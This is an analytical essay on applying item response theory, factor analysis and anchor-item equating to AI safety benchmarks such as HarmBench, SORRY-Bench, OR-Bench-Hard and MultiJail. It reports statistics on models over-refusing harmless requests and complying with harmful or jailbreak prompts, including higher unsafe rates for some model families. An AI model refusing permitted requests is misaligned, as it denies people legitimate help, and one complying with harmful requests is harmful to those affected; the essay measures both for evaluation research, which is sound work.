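In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used these models to test whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains 81 language models' responses to HarmBench, which is also from HELM Safety. Three other HELM Safety datasets might have measured this tendency too, but their average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94 left too little variation to analyse. HarmBench's pass rate was 0.67. Of its 398 usable items, 199 are direct requests for something harmful, 99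 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each statistical model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this with five random splits. They measured accuracy by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model assigned to the actual response, so lower is better. The last column of the table shows the log-loss converted back into a typical value of p.

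| Items | Traits | Log-loss | Typical p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | One, two-parameter curve | 0.470 | 63% |
| All | One, three-parameter curve | 0.322 | 72% |
| All | Three, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Without copyright | One, two-parameter curve | 0.293 | 75% |
| Without copyright | Two, direct and contextual | 0.278 | 76% |

The first row makes the case against a single trait look stronger than it is, because the two-parameter fit behind the 0.470 probably went wrong. The Rasch model, a special case of the two-parameter model, had a log-loss of 0.330 on the same data. Three traits still improved the log-loss by 0.064 over the best one-trait model, and they did better in every split. Seven traits, one for each of HarmBench's subject areas, had a log-loss of 0.255, almost the same as three.

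Most of the improvement seems to come from the copyright requests. Without them, adding a trait improved the log-loss by only 0.015, though it again did so in every split. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, and the copyright trait correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends largely on what a model has memorised, which has little to do with whether it declines dangerous requests. An analyst who wants to link HarmBench to another benchmark could therefore leave out the copyright requests, which are a quarter of the items, so that the rest measure something much closer to a single trait.

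The study also looked for differential item functioning, where an item is harder for one group than for another at the same trait level. When the analysis used one trait for the whole benchmark, 13 items behaved differently for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but only one did when it used a separate trait for each type of request. A single score that mixes unlike items can therefore create apparent differences between developers. However, the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and estimating a trait from fewer items can hide a real difference between developers by absorbing it into the trait estimate.

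### Three factors in eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is the largest study of whether different benchmarks measure the same trait. It collected one response per item from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and scored the responses with each benchmark's prescribed judge.

| Benchmark | Tests | Judge | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | 520 |
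| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | 200 |
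| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity score | 817 |

They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight values of θ, one per benchmark. They then calculated the correlations among these values for the 134 AI models with a valid score on every item, and used factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that could have produced those correlations. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly it depends on a factor. If two benchmarks load 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor and have nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

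A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index, which should be above 0.95, was 0.88 for two factors and 0.97 for three, so the researchers chose three.

The researchers named the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark lie at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench traits correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. When the researchers fitted one trait directly to all the items, HarmBench (0.92) and SORRY-Bench (0.90) again loaded in the opposite direction from OR-Bench-Hard (−0.64).

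TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form a truthfulness factor, which is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). AdvBench and Health-ORSC form a contextual harm factor. Their traits correlate with each other at 0.58, and the factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The evidence against a single trait is strong, but the evidence for exactly three is weaker. Eight benchmarks have only 28 correlations among them. A one-factor model has 8 adjustable numbers to fit them, a two-factor model has 15 and a three-factor model has 21, so some of the better fit comes from flexibility. Even with three factors, the RMSEA never reached the level for close fit. A standard test for the number of factors compares the data with random numbers. One version of this test gave three factors and another gave two.

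The researchers also fitted multidimensional models to all 5,055 usable items at once and checked how well these predicted the responses of AI models left out of the fitting. A second trait improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. A criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured two traits. The researchers firmly conclude that there are at least two traits and treat three as a useful description.

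The two smaller factors rest on two benchmarks each, so their loadings are poorly determined. The truthfulness factor is nearly independent of refusal strictness, so its loadings are estimated mainly from one correlation, about 0.52, between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. Loadings of 0.72 and 0.72 would produce this correlation, but so would 0.55 and 0.95, so we can't tell which benchmark the factor mostly reflects.

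The correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is the most encouraging result here for linking safety benchmarks. It equals the correlation between the SAT and ACT mathematics sections, for which Dorans thought a concordance table was justified. But it may not hold for all of HarmBench. The study includes only 296 HarmBench items, of which 196 are direct requests. HarmBench has 100 contextual requests, which would account for the rest, so the researchers probably left out the copyright items, which fitted worst in HELM Safety's data.

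Both projects also used their fitted models to shorten benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues reproduced rankings well with at least 80% fewer items on most of the benchmarks they studied, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* did so with 97% to 99% fewer items on several.

### Could scoring have produced a factor?

AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the two benchmarks behind the contextual harm factor, are also the only two scored by string matching. A string-matching judge searches a response for set phrases, typically ones that models use to refuse. It will miss a refusal in unusual words, and it may count a helpful answer as a refusal if the answer opens with an apology. Models differ in phrasing, so a model with an unusual style would get the wrong score on both benchmarks, and this alone would make the two sets of scores correlate.

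AdvBench's position makes the explanation more plausible. The study's table lists AdvBench as a test of refusing harmful requests, like HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so we would expect it to load on refusal strictness with them. The title of the Health-ORSC paper presents that benchmark as a measure of over-refusal and safe completion, which sounds quite different from what AdvBench tests. The judge is the clearest thing AdvBench and Health-ORSC have in common.

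The appendices to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* vary the number of factors, the extraction method and the level of analysis, but not the scoring, so the scoring explanation is an untested inference. There is also some evidence against it. AdvBench and Health-ORSC lack the strong negative relation with OR-Bench-Hard that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have. If string matching only added errors to a measure of strictness, it should have weakened AdvBench's relations with OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench in the same proportion. The researchers cite the different patterns as a reason for keeping the factors separate. A model may be able to refuse obviously harmful requests without becoming more likely to refuse harmless ones.

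Rescoring the saved AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge would help show where the contextual harm factor comes from. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal factor, the contextual harm factor would have come mostly from the scoring, and it might be possible to link AdvBench to HarmBench after all.

The truthfulness factor also has a puzzling grouping, though its benchmarks don't share a judge. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should decline, yet it groups with a test of common misconceptions rather than with the other refusal benchmarks. In their summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers say they "eyeballed carefully" the loading patterns behind the factor names, which could use more validation. The correlations matter more for linking than the names do, and they show that neither a benchmark's title nor its type of prompt reliably indicates which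 other benchmarks it could be linked with.

### Is over-refusal the same trait in reverse?

If OR-Bench-Hard measured only refusal strictness, an analyst could reverse its scores and link it to HarmBench. Reversing them raises the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. The researchers also used 25 well-chosen items to estimate how models rank on the average of the three benchmarks. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard first raised the rank correlation with the full result from 0.79 to 0.96.

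A high score on the reversed scale means that a model refuses often, whether or not it should, so the scale would be consistent but would not measure safety. The reversal also discards information. Two benchmarks with a correlation of −0.77 share 59% of their variance, and two with a correlation of −0.67 share 45%. Some of the remaining variance is measurement error, but much of it probably reflects differences in how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Models that are better at this do well on both kinds of benchmark.

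The strength of the trade-off also depends on the prompts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that attends to patients. The rate at which models carried out harmful instructions had almost no correlation with the rate at which they refused harmless ones (−0.099). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.14, so a trade-off as strong as the one on OR-Bench-Hard is very unlikely for these instructions.

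One reason may be that the harmless instructions were easier. On average the models refused 11.9% of them, and 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10%, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores. OR-Bench-Hard is the deliberately difficult part of *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. A strict model will refuse many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones but few that are clearly harmless. Two over-refusal benchmarks could therefore relate differently to the same benchmark of harmful requests, and a link computed for one would not apply to the other.

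### How much is general capability?

Benchmarks can also correlate because they all depend on something other than safety. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated with general capability. They called it "safetywashing" to present improvements in capability as progress on safety. If two safety benchmarks both measured mainly capability, an analyst could link their scores accurately and still learn little about safety.

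*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, provides a later test of this finding. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional item response model to 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, but the fitting procedure did not use these labels. It still found two main dimensions, which matched general reasoning and safety, every time Ai2 ran the analysis.

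The table gives each safety benchmark's correlation with the two dimensions. The sign of the safety dimension appears to be reversed in Ai2's published figures, because the jailbreak benchmarks have large negative values. The last column therefore flips the sign.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety (sign reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
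| Do-Anything-Now | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

The safetywashing finding clearly holds for BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes. Its questions require a model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may reflect poor reasoning more than prejudice. WMDP, a biological weapons test, also depends on capability, but in the opposite direction, because models score higher when they don't know the answers. If general reasoning were the only connection between the two tests, their expected correlation would be about 0.85 × −0.89 = −0.76. Reversing one test's scores would make this correlation positive, and an analyst could then present it as a meaningful link between stereotyping and biological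 weapons knowledge.

The finding does not hold for the first six benchmarks in the table, which mostly test refusal of harmful requests. General reasoning accounts for at most 16% of the variance in their scores, while the safety dimension accounts for 71% or more. These benchmarks seem to measure a common trait mostly separate from capability, which is consistent with the high correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The figures somewhat overstate how well the dimensions explain the scores, since each benchmark's own questions helped define the dimensions. Ai2 also warns that another mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that the models it studied all date from March 2025 or earlier.

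Individual benchmarks also contained items that tracked different dimensions. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for over-refusal. The harmful prompts tracked the safety dimension, while the harmless ones were more closely associated with general reasoning. XSTest, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts more evenly, correlated with both dimensions. HarmBench's copyright items again differed from the rest, this time by being more associated with general reasoning.

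The WildJailbreak result suggests why over-refusal depends on more than strictness. When a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one, a model must work out that it is harmless before answering, and better reasoning should help. Performance on such prompts would then depend on both how strict the model is and how well it understands the request. If so, linking two over-refusal benchmarks would require both to combine strictness and understanding in roughly the same proportions.

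### When more is not better

All the curves so far rise with θ, or fall if we reverse the score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shape suits capabilities, which are what a model can do, but not propensities, which are what it tends to do. More mathematical ability never makes a mathematics problem harder, but too much risk aversion can lead to a bad decision, as can too little.

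They therefore give each item an ideal band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P = K × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))

The constant K makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The researchers also increase a for narrow bands, so that the chance stays close to one half at each limit. The results below are for an item with l = −1, u = 3 and a starting value of a = 1.

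| θ | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| −3 | 4% |
| −1 | 54% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 5 | 4% |

If u is so high that no model comes near it, the falling curve has no effect and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. This special case, with only a rising curve, is correct when a model can't have too much of the trait.

To test the method, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push twelve language models towards one extreme or the other on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. In most cases the estimated θ had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the strength of the push. On six benchmarks not designed to test propensities, adding the estimates to a description of each question's demands slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right, but only when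 the predictions were for a benchmark left out of the fitting.

Refusal was not among the four propensities, so applying the model to safety benchmarks is an inference. It is also not among the 28 propensities covered by *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later set of rating scales and test questions. The bands are also hard to set. When a language model rated the questions in that set, it gave exactly the intended band for only 30.5% of them, although both limits were within one level of the intended limits for 83.2%.

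Whether the objection applies depends on the item. If an item is a plainly harmful request and any refusal counts as a pass, a model can't be too strict, so a rising curve fits. This covers most of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A harmless request sets only an upper limit on strictness, so its curve falls as strictness rises. An item has both limits, and a hill-shaped curve, if its judge scores a careful partial answer above both a flat refusal and full compliance. *OR-Bench* recommends finer distinctions of this kind and calls refusal "a false binary", because a model can respond without refusing and without giving the harmful answer. A combined score for harmful and harmless prompts can also be hill-shaped, even if every item has only one limit.

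Suppose an analyst fits a rising curve to the item in the table. If the panel has as many models above θ = 1 as below it, the rise and the fall cancel, and the estimated discrimination is close to zero. The item looks uninformative, and a filter like the one Li and colleagues used would remove it. If nearly all the models are below θ = 1, the rising curve fits well and the item looks excellent. When developers later release stricter models that fail the item, an analyst using that curve would mistake their failures for excessive compliance. A link based on the earlier panel would give the wrong scores to the models that had changed most.

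The table also shows a problem that no choice of panel can fix. A model with θ = −1, which complies too readily, and a model with θ = 3, which refuses too much, both pass 54% of the time, so they would have the same score on a benchmark made of such items. Equipercentile equating uses only the score, so it would give both models the same converted score on a second benchmark, even if that benchmark contained only harmful requests and the stricter model would pass nearly all of them.

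## What could serve as an anchor between safety benchmarks?

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are good candidates for a link because they seem to measure much the same tendency to refuse harmful requests. If one group of models was tested on HarmBench and another on SORRY-Bench, the analyst needs something to connect the groups. This can be a set of anchor prompts that both groups answer, or a set of models tested on both benchmarks. Examination boards mostly use anchor items and have worked out in some detail what makes a good set.

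### What testing organisations ask of an anchor

One shared item is enough in theory to link two tests, but *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* points out that hardly any item fully reflects the trait and works the same way in both groups. Testing organisations therefore use many shared items and hope that their flaws average out.

*An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) advises that anchor items should mirror the tests in content and statistical properties and make up at least 20% of a test's length. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rule of 20 items or 20% of the test, whichever is more. In an earlier study it cites, sets of 10 to 30 anchor items worked well alongside 45 unshared items, but a set of five did not. For the 440 instructions in SORRY-Bench, 20% is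 88, or exactly two from each of the 44 categories. Taking all 88 from nine categories would meet the length rule, but the anchor would not mirror the benchmark's content.

Later work suggests that the anchor may not need to copy the test's statistical properties too. Sinharay and Holland (2006), in *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating*, found that anchors with a narrower spread of difficulty performed as well as miniature versions of the whole test. A theoretical study, *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating*, found that items of medium difficulty give the highest correlation between anchor and test scores. When most models refuse most requests in a safety benchmark, a faithful miniature consists largely of prompts that every model passes, which give almost no information about how two panels differ. An anchor could instead copy the benchmark's mix of topics but use the harder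 prompts within each.

Highly discriminating anchors also strongly improved the results when Weber and colleagues simulated tests of 20 to 80 items, with anchors making up 5% to 25% of each. Samples of fewer than 100 people gave inadequate estimates, and many panels of language models are smaller than that. Selecting for discrimination can also increase error, as it did when Habba and colleagues chose the most discriminating questions to represent a whole dataset. An analyst should therefore probably look for discriminating prompts within each topic rather than across the whole benchmark.

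Anchor questions must also be given under the same conditions in both benchmarks. Examination boards try to keep an anchor question in about the same place in both exams, because tired or hurried candidates do worse on late questions. For language models that answer each prompt in a fresh session, the conditions to match are the system prompt, the sampling settings and the limit on response length.

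Finally, the anchors' parameters should be stable. Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil (2026), in *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift*, list curriculum changes and item exposure among the main causes of drift in these parameters. They simulated a 40-item test with eight anchors and raised the difficulty of one or two anchors by up to 0.5. When no responses were missing, this made the link less precise but did not noticeably bias it. This is unsurprising, since raising the difficulty of two anchors by 0.5 changes the average difficulty of all eight by only 0.125.

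Many safety prompts could drift in difficulty at once. If a developer decided that its models should start giving legal advice, every SORRY-Bench prompt about legal advice would become harder for them to pass. This would be more like a curriculum change, which can affect many exam questions, than the leak of a single question.

### Prompts that safety benchmarks already share

The simplest anchor would be a set of prompts that two benchmarks already share. AdvBench and HarmBench are obvious candidates because both collect harmful requests. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), a study of safety training, compared 250 of AdvBench's 520 requests with those in HarmBench. It found no duplicates, even ignoring trivial formatting differences, though some requests had related aims. Related requests aren't similar enough to serve as an anchor, because even rewording a request can change its difficulty,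 as it did in SORRY-Bench.

Some studies reuse an entire set of prompts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* does this with XSTest, but it also changed the judge and the scoring categories. An item includes its scoring, so reusing the prompts alone does not make the items the same. An analyst with the saved responses could score both sets of responses the same way before using the prompts as anchors.

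Repetition within a benchmark also reduces the number of useful anchors. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of the prompts in AdvBench are nearly identical to others in the dataset. HarmBench is also more repetitive than GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the study used for comparison.

Near-copies violate local independence, the assumption that responses to different items are unrelated once we know a model's trait. A model with an unusual weakness on one prompt will have it on the copy too. Suppose each anchor item's difficulty differs between two panels by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 unrelated items, the average difference has a standard error of 0.5 / √20 = 0.11. If the 20 items are ten pairs of copies, and both copies in a pair differ by the same amount, the standard error rises to 0.5 / √10 = 0.16.

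Researchers can create the overlap themselves. They could give 88 of SORRY-Bench's prompts to the models tested on HarmBench. But these prompts would represent only SORRY-Bench, so it would be better to also give some HarmBench prompts to the models tested on SORRY-Bench. Topics that appear in only one benchmark would remain a problem, because no anchor can represent both tests when their content differs.

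### When an item is harder for one group

The prompts the analyst chooses must work the same way in both panels. If they do not, they show differential item functioning (DIF). Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, stress that a difference in pass rates is not DIF in itself. Newer models may pass a prompt more often because they are safer. The prompt shows DIF only if they pass it more often than older models with the same θ. DIF is uniform if the difference in log-odds is the same at every θ, and non-uniform if it changes with θ because the prompt's discrimination differs between the groups.

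Lord's chi-square test looks for both kinds. The analyst estimates the item's parameters separately in each group, puts them on one scale and compares the differences with their standard errors (SE). If the errors in a and b are uncorrelated, the statistic is

χ² = (b₁ − b₂)² / (SE(b₁)² + SE(b₂)²) + (a₁ − a₂)² / (SE(a₁)² + SE(a₂)²)

The full version also accounts for correlated errors. If the item works the same way in both groups, χ² exceeds 5.99 only about 5% of the time.

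Suppose a prompt has b = 0.2 and a = 1.0 in one panel and b = 0.8 and a = 1.3 in another, with a standard error of 0.2 for each estimate. Then χ² is 4.5 + 1.1 = 5.6, which is just too small for the test to flag the prompt. With standard errors of 0.1, which would take about four times as many models, the same differences give 22.5. The test can therefore miss harmful DIF when the panels are small, and it will flag differences too small to matter when they are very large. Wallin and Huang recommend looking at effect size as well as statistical significance.

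### Anchors are needed to find bad anchors

Lord's test requires both sets of parameters to be on one scale already. Analysts usually use anchors to put them there, so they need good anchors before they can test which anchors are good.

An example from Wallin and Huang shows why the data alone cannot determine which items can serve as anchors. The table below gives the true differences in log-odds for five Rasch items, where a positive number means the item is easier for the second group. The last column shows what an analyst would conclude after choosing the fifth item as the anchor.

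| Item | True difference | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The wrong anchor also raises the second group's average trait by 0.8. Both columns predict the same responses. If the second group were newer models trained on the last two prompts, they would look 0.8 units safer than they are, and the other three prompts would seem to have become harder.

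The differences between items are the same in both columns. Items 4 and 5, for example, are 0.2 apart in each. The analyst can therefore tell from the responses that some items have changed relative to others, but not which ones. Identifying them requires an assumption about the overall pattern. Robust linking methods, for example, assume that most anchors are unchanged. That assumption holds here, so aligning the groups at the median gives the correct answer.

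Another common approach is to start with a provisional set of anchors, remove those that show DIF, and repeat until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable set may still contain bad anchors, because each round measures the items on a scale set by the previous round. An analyst who then treats the chosen set as known in advance will also understate the uncertainty of the results.

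### An anchored scale across ten languages

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to safety prompts. They used MultiJail, which contains 315 harmful prompts, each in English and nine other languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them with four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 1 to 5, with 0 for invalid ones, and they counted a 4 or 5 as safe. The resulting safe or unsafe labels matched those of two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of a sample.

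Translations suit an anchor study well, because every prompt in one language has a counterpart in the others. But a counterpart may not be equally difficult, so the researchers extended the two-parameter curve to separate several possible reasons for an unsafe response:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]))

P is the probability of a safe response. θ, a and b mean what they did before, with b measured in English. δ (delta) is how much safer a configuration is in a given language than in English. γ (gamma) is how much harder that language makes all prompts, and τ (tau), the DIF, is how much harder it makes a particular prompt beyond γ. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

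On a prompt with a = 2 and b = 0, a configuration with θ = 1 responds safely 88% of the time in English. If γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.5 in Swahili, that falls to 60%, even though the configuration's own safety is unchanged.

Without anchors, γ and τ would be hard to tell apart. If every prompt were 0.3 harder in Swahili, either γ = 0.3 or τ = 0.3 for every prompt could explain it. Setting τ close to zero for the anchors attributes their average shift to the language. Anchors do not separate γ from δ, though, because adding the same amount to γ and to every configuration's δ leaves the predictions unchanged. Whether we conclude that Swahili prompts are harder or that all the models are less safe in Swahili therefore depends on the assumptions built into the estimates. This problem does not affect comparisons between models or between prompts.

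### How the researchers chose 40 anchors

To choose the anchors, Zhang and colleagues set aside prompts with a rate of safe responses below 5% or above 95%. For each remaining prompt, they calculated Lord's χ² between English and each other language, averaged the results across languages, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. This is twice the minimum of 20 but well short of the 63 prompts that would make up 20% of the benchmark.

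Because the study selected its anchors by a rule of thumb, it did not force their τ to be exactly zero. It gave them a tight normal prior, N(0, 0.01), which allows only slight deviations from zero. If 0.01 is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.1, compared with a median size of 0.46 for the study's estimated gaps. The other prompts had a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values of τ towards zero but lets a few be large.

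The usual method of repeatedly removing suspicious items failed. After the first filter, it left no anchors, because hardly any prompt works identically in ten languages. Without the filter, it selected prompts too similar in difficulty to separate γ from τ.

Two other DIF tests, which do not need an item response scale, broadly supported the choice of anchors. The anchors are clearly better than the other candidates, but they are not free of DIF. One of the tests flagged the average anchor for non-uniform DIF in 3.0 of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. Some of these flags may be for tiny effects, since with this much data the test can detect even those.

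The estimates also showed that some prompts are unsuitable as anchors. By far the largest values of τ were for a question about how to hot-wire a car. A native speaker found that the Bengali version is about warming a car instead, and models gave safe responses to it only 43% of the time. Helpful answers to this harmless question may well have counted as unsafe. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ, so such errors matter mainly for individual prompts.

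### Testing the selection with bad anchors

With real data, nobody knows which prompts are free of DIF. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated responses from 61 configurations to 315 prompts in ten languages and gave DIF to a known share of the prompts. In two conditions, the difficulty of each affected prompt changed by 0.46. Half of these prompts became harder and half became easier in one condition, and all of them became harder in the other. In a third condition, the changes in difficulty followed the pattern estimated from the real data, where 59% were increases. The table gives the average share of prompts with DIF among the 40 chosen anchors, over 300 simulations for each combination.

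| Prompts with DIF | Equal numbers harder and easier | All harder | Pattern from the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

Choosing anchors at random would give roughly the share of bad anchors shown in the first column. The method does far better as long as the changes partly cancel out. But when half of the prompts become harder, it does worse than chance, choosing about 24 bad anchors out of 40, because so many prompts shift in the same direction that the unchanged ones look like the exceptions. If all anchors were weighted equally, the estimated language effect would then be off by about 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.28.

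Zhang and colleagues call the last column a consistency check, because its pattern came from estimates that already relied on their anchors. The "all harder" column is the most relevant to linking benchmarks over time, but with the direction reversed, because training on public prompts should make nearly all of them easier, whereas translation can make a prompt harder or easier. The method would probably still work if developers had trained on a tenth of the prompts, but not if they had trained on half.

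### One factor in many languages

The scale also requires the prompts to measure the same trait. Zhang and colleagues checked this with factor analysis, comparing the first two eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation in responses the two strongest patterns explain. The first was 7.37 times the second on MultiJail and 3.31 times on XSafety, another multilingual benchmark. They call a single trait well supported on MultiJail but borderline on XSafety, where the ratio was only slightly above the threshold of 3 they had set for using one trait.

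This agrees with the earlier finding that tests of refusing harmful requests have much in common. It does not show that safety as a whole is one trait, since MultiJail has no separate set of harmless requests on which refusing counts as a failure. GPT-5.2 rated how harmful the English prompts look and classed 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, but refusing them still counted as safe.

The choice of models may also have affected the ratio. Configurations of xAI's Grok gave unsafe responses between 5.3% and 28.1% of the time, while no other family exceeded 11.8%. A large difference between one family and the rest could produce a strong first factor even if the other models differed in more complicated ways. Averaging ten responses per prompt also strengthens the first factor. In a simulation with a single trait, the first component explained 24% of the variation with one response per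 prompt and 73% with ten. Ratios from studies with different numbers of responses per prompt are therefore not comparable.

The effect of language varied between models. Earlier studies had found models less safe in languages with little training data, but 22 of the 61 configurations gave the most unsafe responses in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts explained little of this difference, as it occurred in only about 2% of the Grok responses that the researchers checked. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but these included more GPT models and fewer Grok models. A link between languages based mainly on one developer's models could therefore be wrong for another's,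 which is a general problem with DIF between model families.

Different settings of the same model also had almost identical values of θ, so for linking purposes the 61 configurations are closer to 16 independent models. Fitting only one configuration of each model barely changed the models' order, which supports the ranking, but 16 models is still a small sample for detecting DIF.

Changing the reference language affected the individual prompts more. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages in place of English and compared the lists of the 100 largest gaps. On average, two lists shared about 55 entries. That is much more than chance would produce, but an analyst could still reject different anchors depending on the reference language.

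### A lookup table against the item response model

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the fitted model predicted responses left out of the fitting. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response has a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared the item response model with several simple averages, including a lookup table of how often models responded safely to each prompt in each language.

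| Data left out | Item response model | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of responses | 0.939 | 0.894 |
| One language | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| One family of models | 0.834 | 0.863 |

When a language was missing, the item response model did much better than the lookup table, which had no entries for that language. The item response model could still use information about the prompts and models from the other languages. A simple average for each model reached 0.701 in that test.

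When a whole model family was missing, the lookup table did better than the item response model. The item response model lost its main advantage because it had no responses from which to estimate those models' θ, while the other families still supplied the rates in the table. The lookup table can't replace a link, because it makes the same prediction for every new model and so can't rank them. But its success shows that calibrated prompts are of little use for a new model until that model has answered some of them. An anchor design meets this condition because every model answers the anchors.

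### A calibrated bank from nine models

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents a set of calibrated prompts that new models could answer to provide an anchor. Its system, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, has separate scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following instructions and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Wang, Yu and Zhang call all the calibrated prompts anchors, although no second benchmark shares them yet. Moses lists a similar design in educational testing, in which a new test form includes some items from an already calibrated pool.

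The panel had nine open-weight models, and each answered every item 40 times. Wang and colleagues kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293 items for harmful requests and 299 for over-refusal. They then fitted the Rasch model and set the panel's average θ to zero. To place a new model on the scale, they keep the item difficulties fixed and estimate only the model's θ.

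To test the stability of the scales, the items were recalibrated with one panel model left out at a time. The order of difficulty hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978 in all four categories. The median change in an item's difficulty was about 0.1, but the 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.52, depending on the category. The typical change was 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as in data simulated from the fitted Rasch model. The choice of panel models therefore affects the difficulties more than chance would explain, although the estimated θ of the omitted model never changed by more than 0.082.

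Larger problems arose outside the panel's range. On the scale for harmful requests, the panel's models scored from −0.76 to 1.05, but three of five new models scored higher. The highest, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated θ of 3.60 when it answered all the anchors. Wang and colleagues then added 47 harder items, calibrated on the original panel, and the estimate fell to 3.28. That change is about ten times the reported standard error of 0.03, which was calculated as if the item difficulties were known.

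The panel can't determine such difficulties well because even its safest model would pass an item with b = 3.3 only about 10% of the time, or four times in 40 attempts, and the others would pass it less often. Including some of the strictest models in the calibration panel would be a better way to link safety benchmarks for those models than relying on harder prompts alone.

### Anchor prompts or shared models?

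Examination boards use anchor items largely because they can't easily get candidates to sit two full tests. Cook and Eignor note that even paying SAT candidates to do so would probably not be practical in the long run. This difficulty doesn't apply to language models. If the prompts and models are available, running 20 models on both benchmarks may be easier than choosing and checking 88 anchors.

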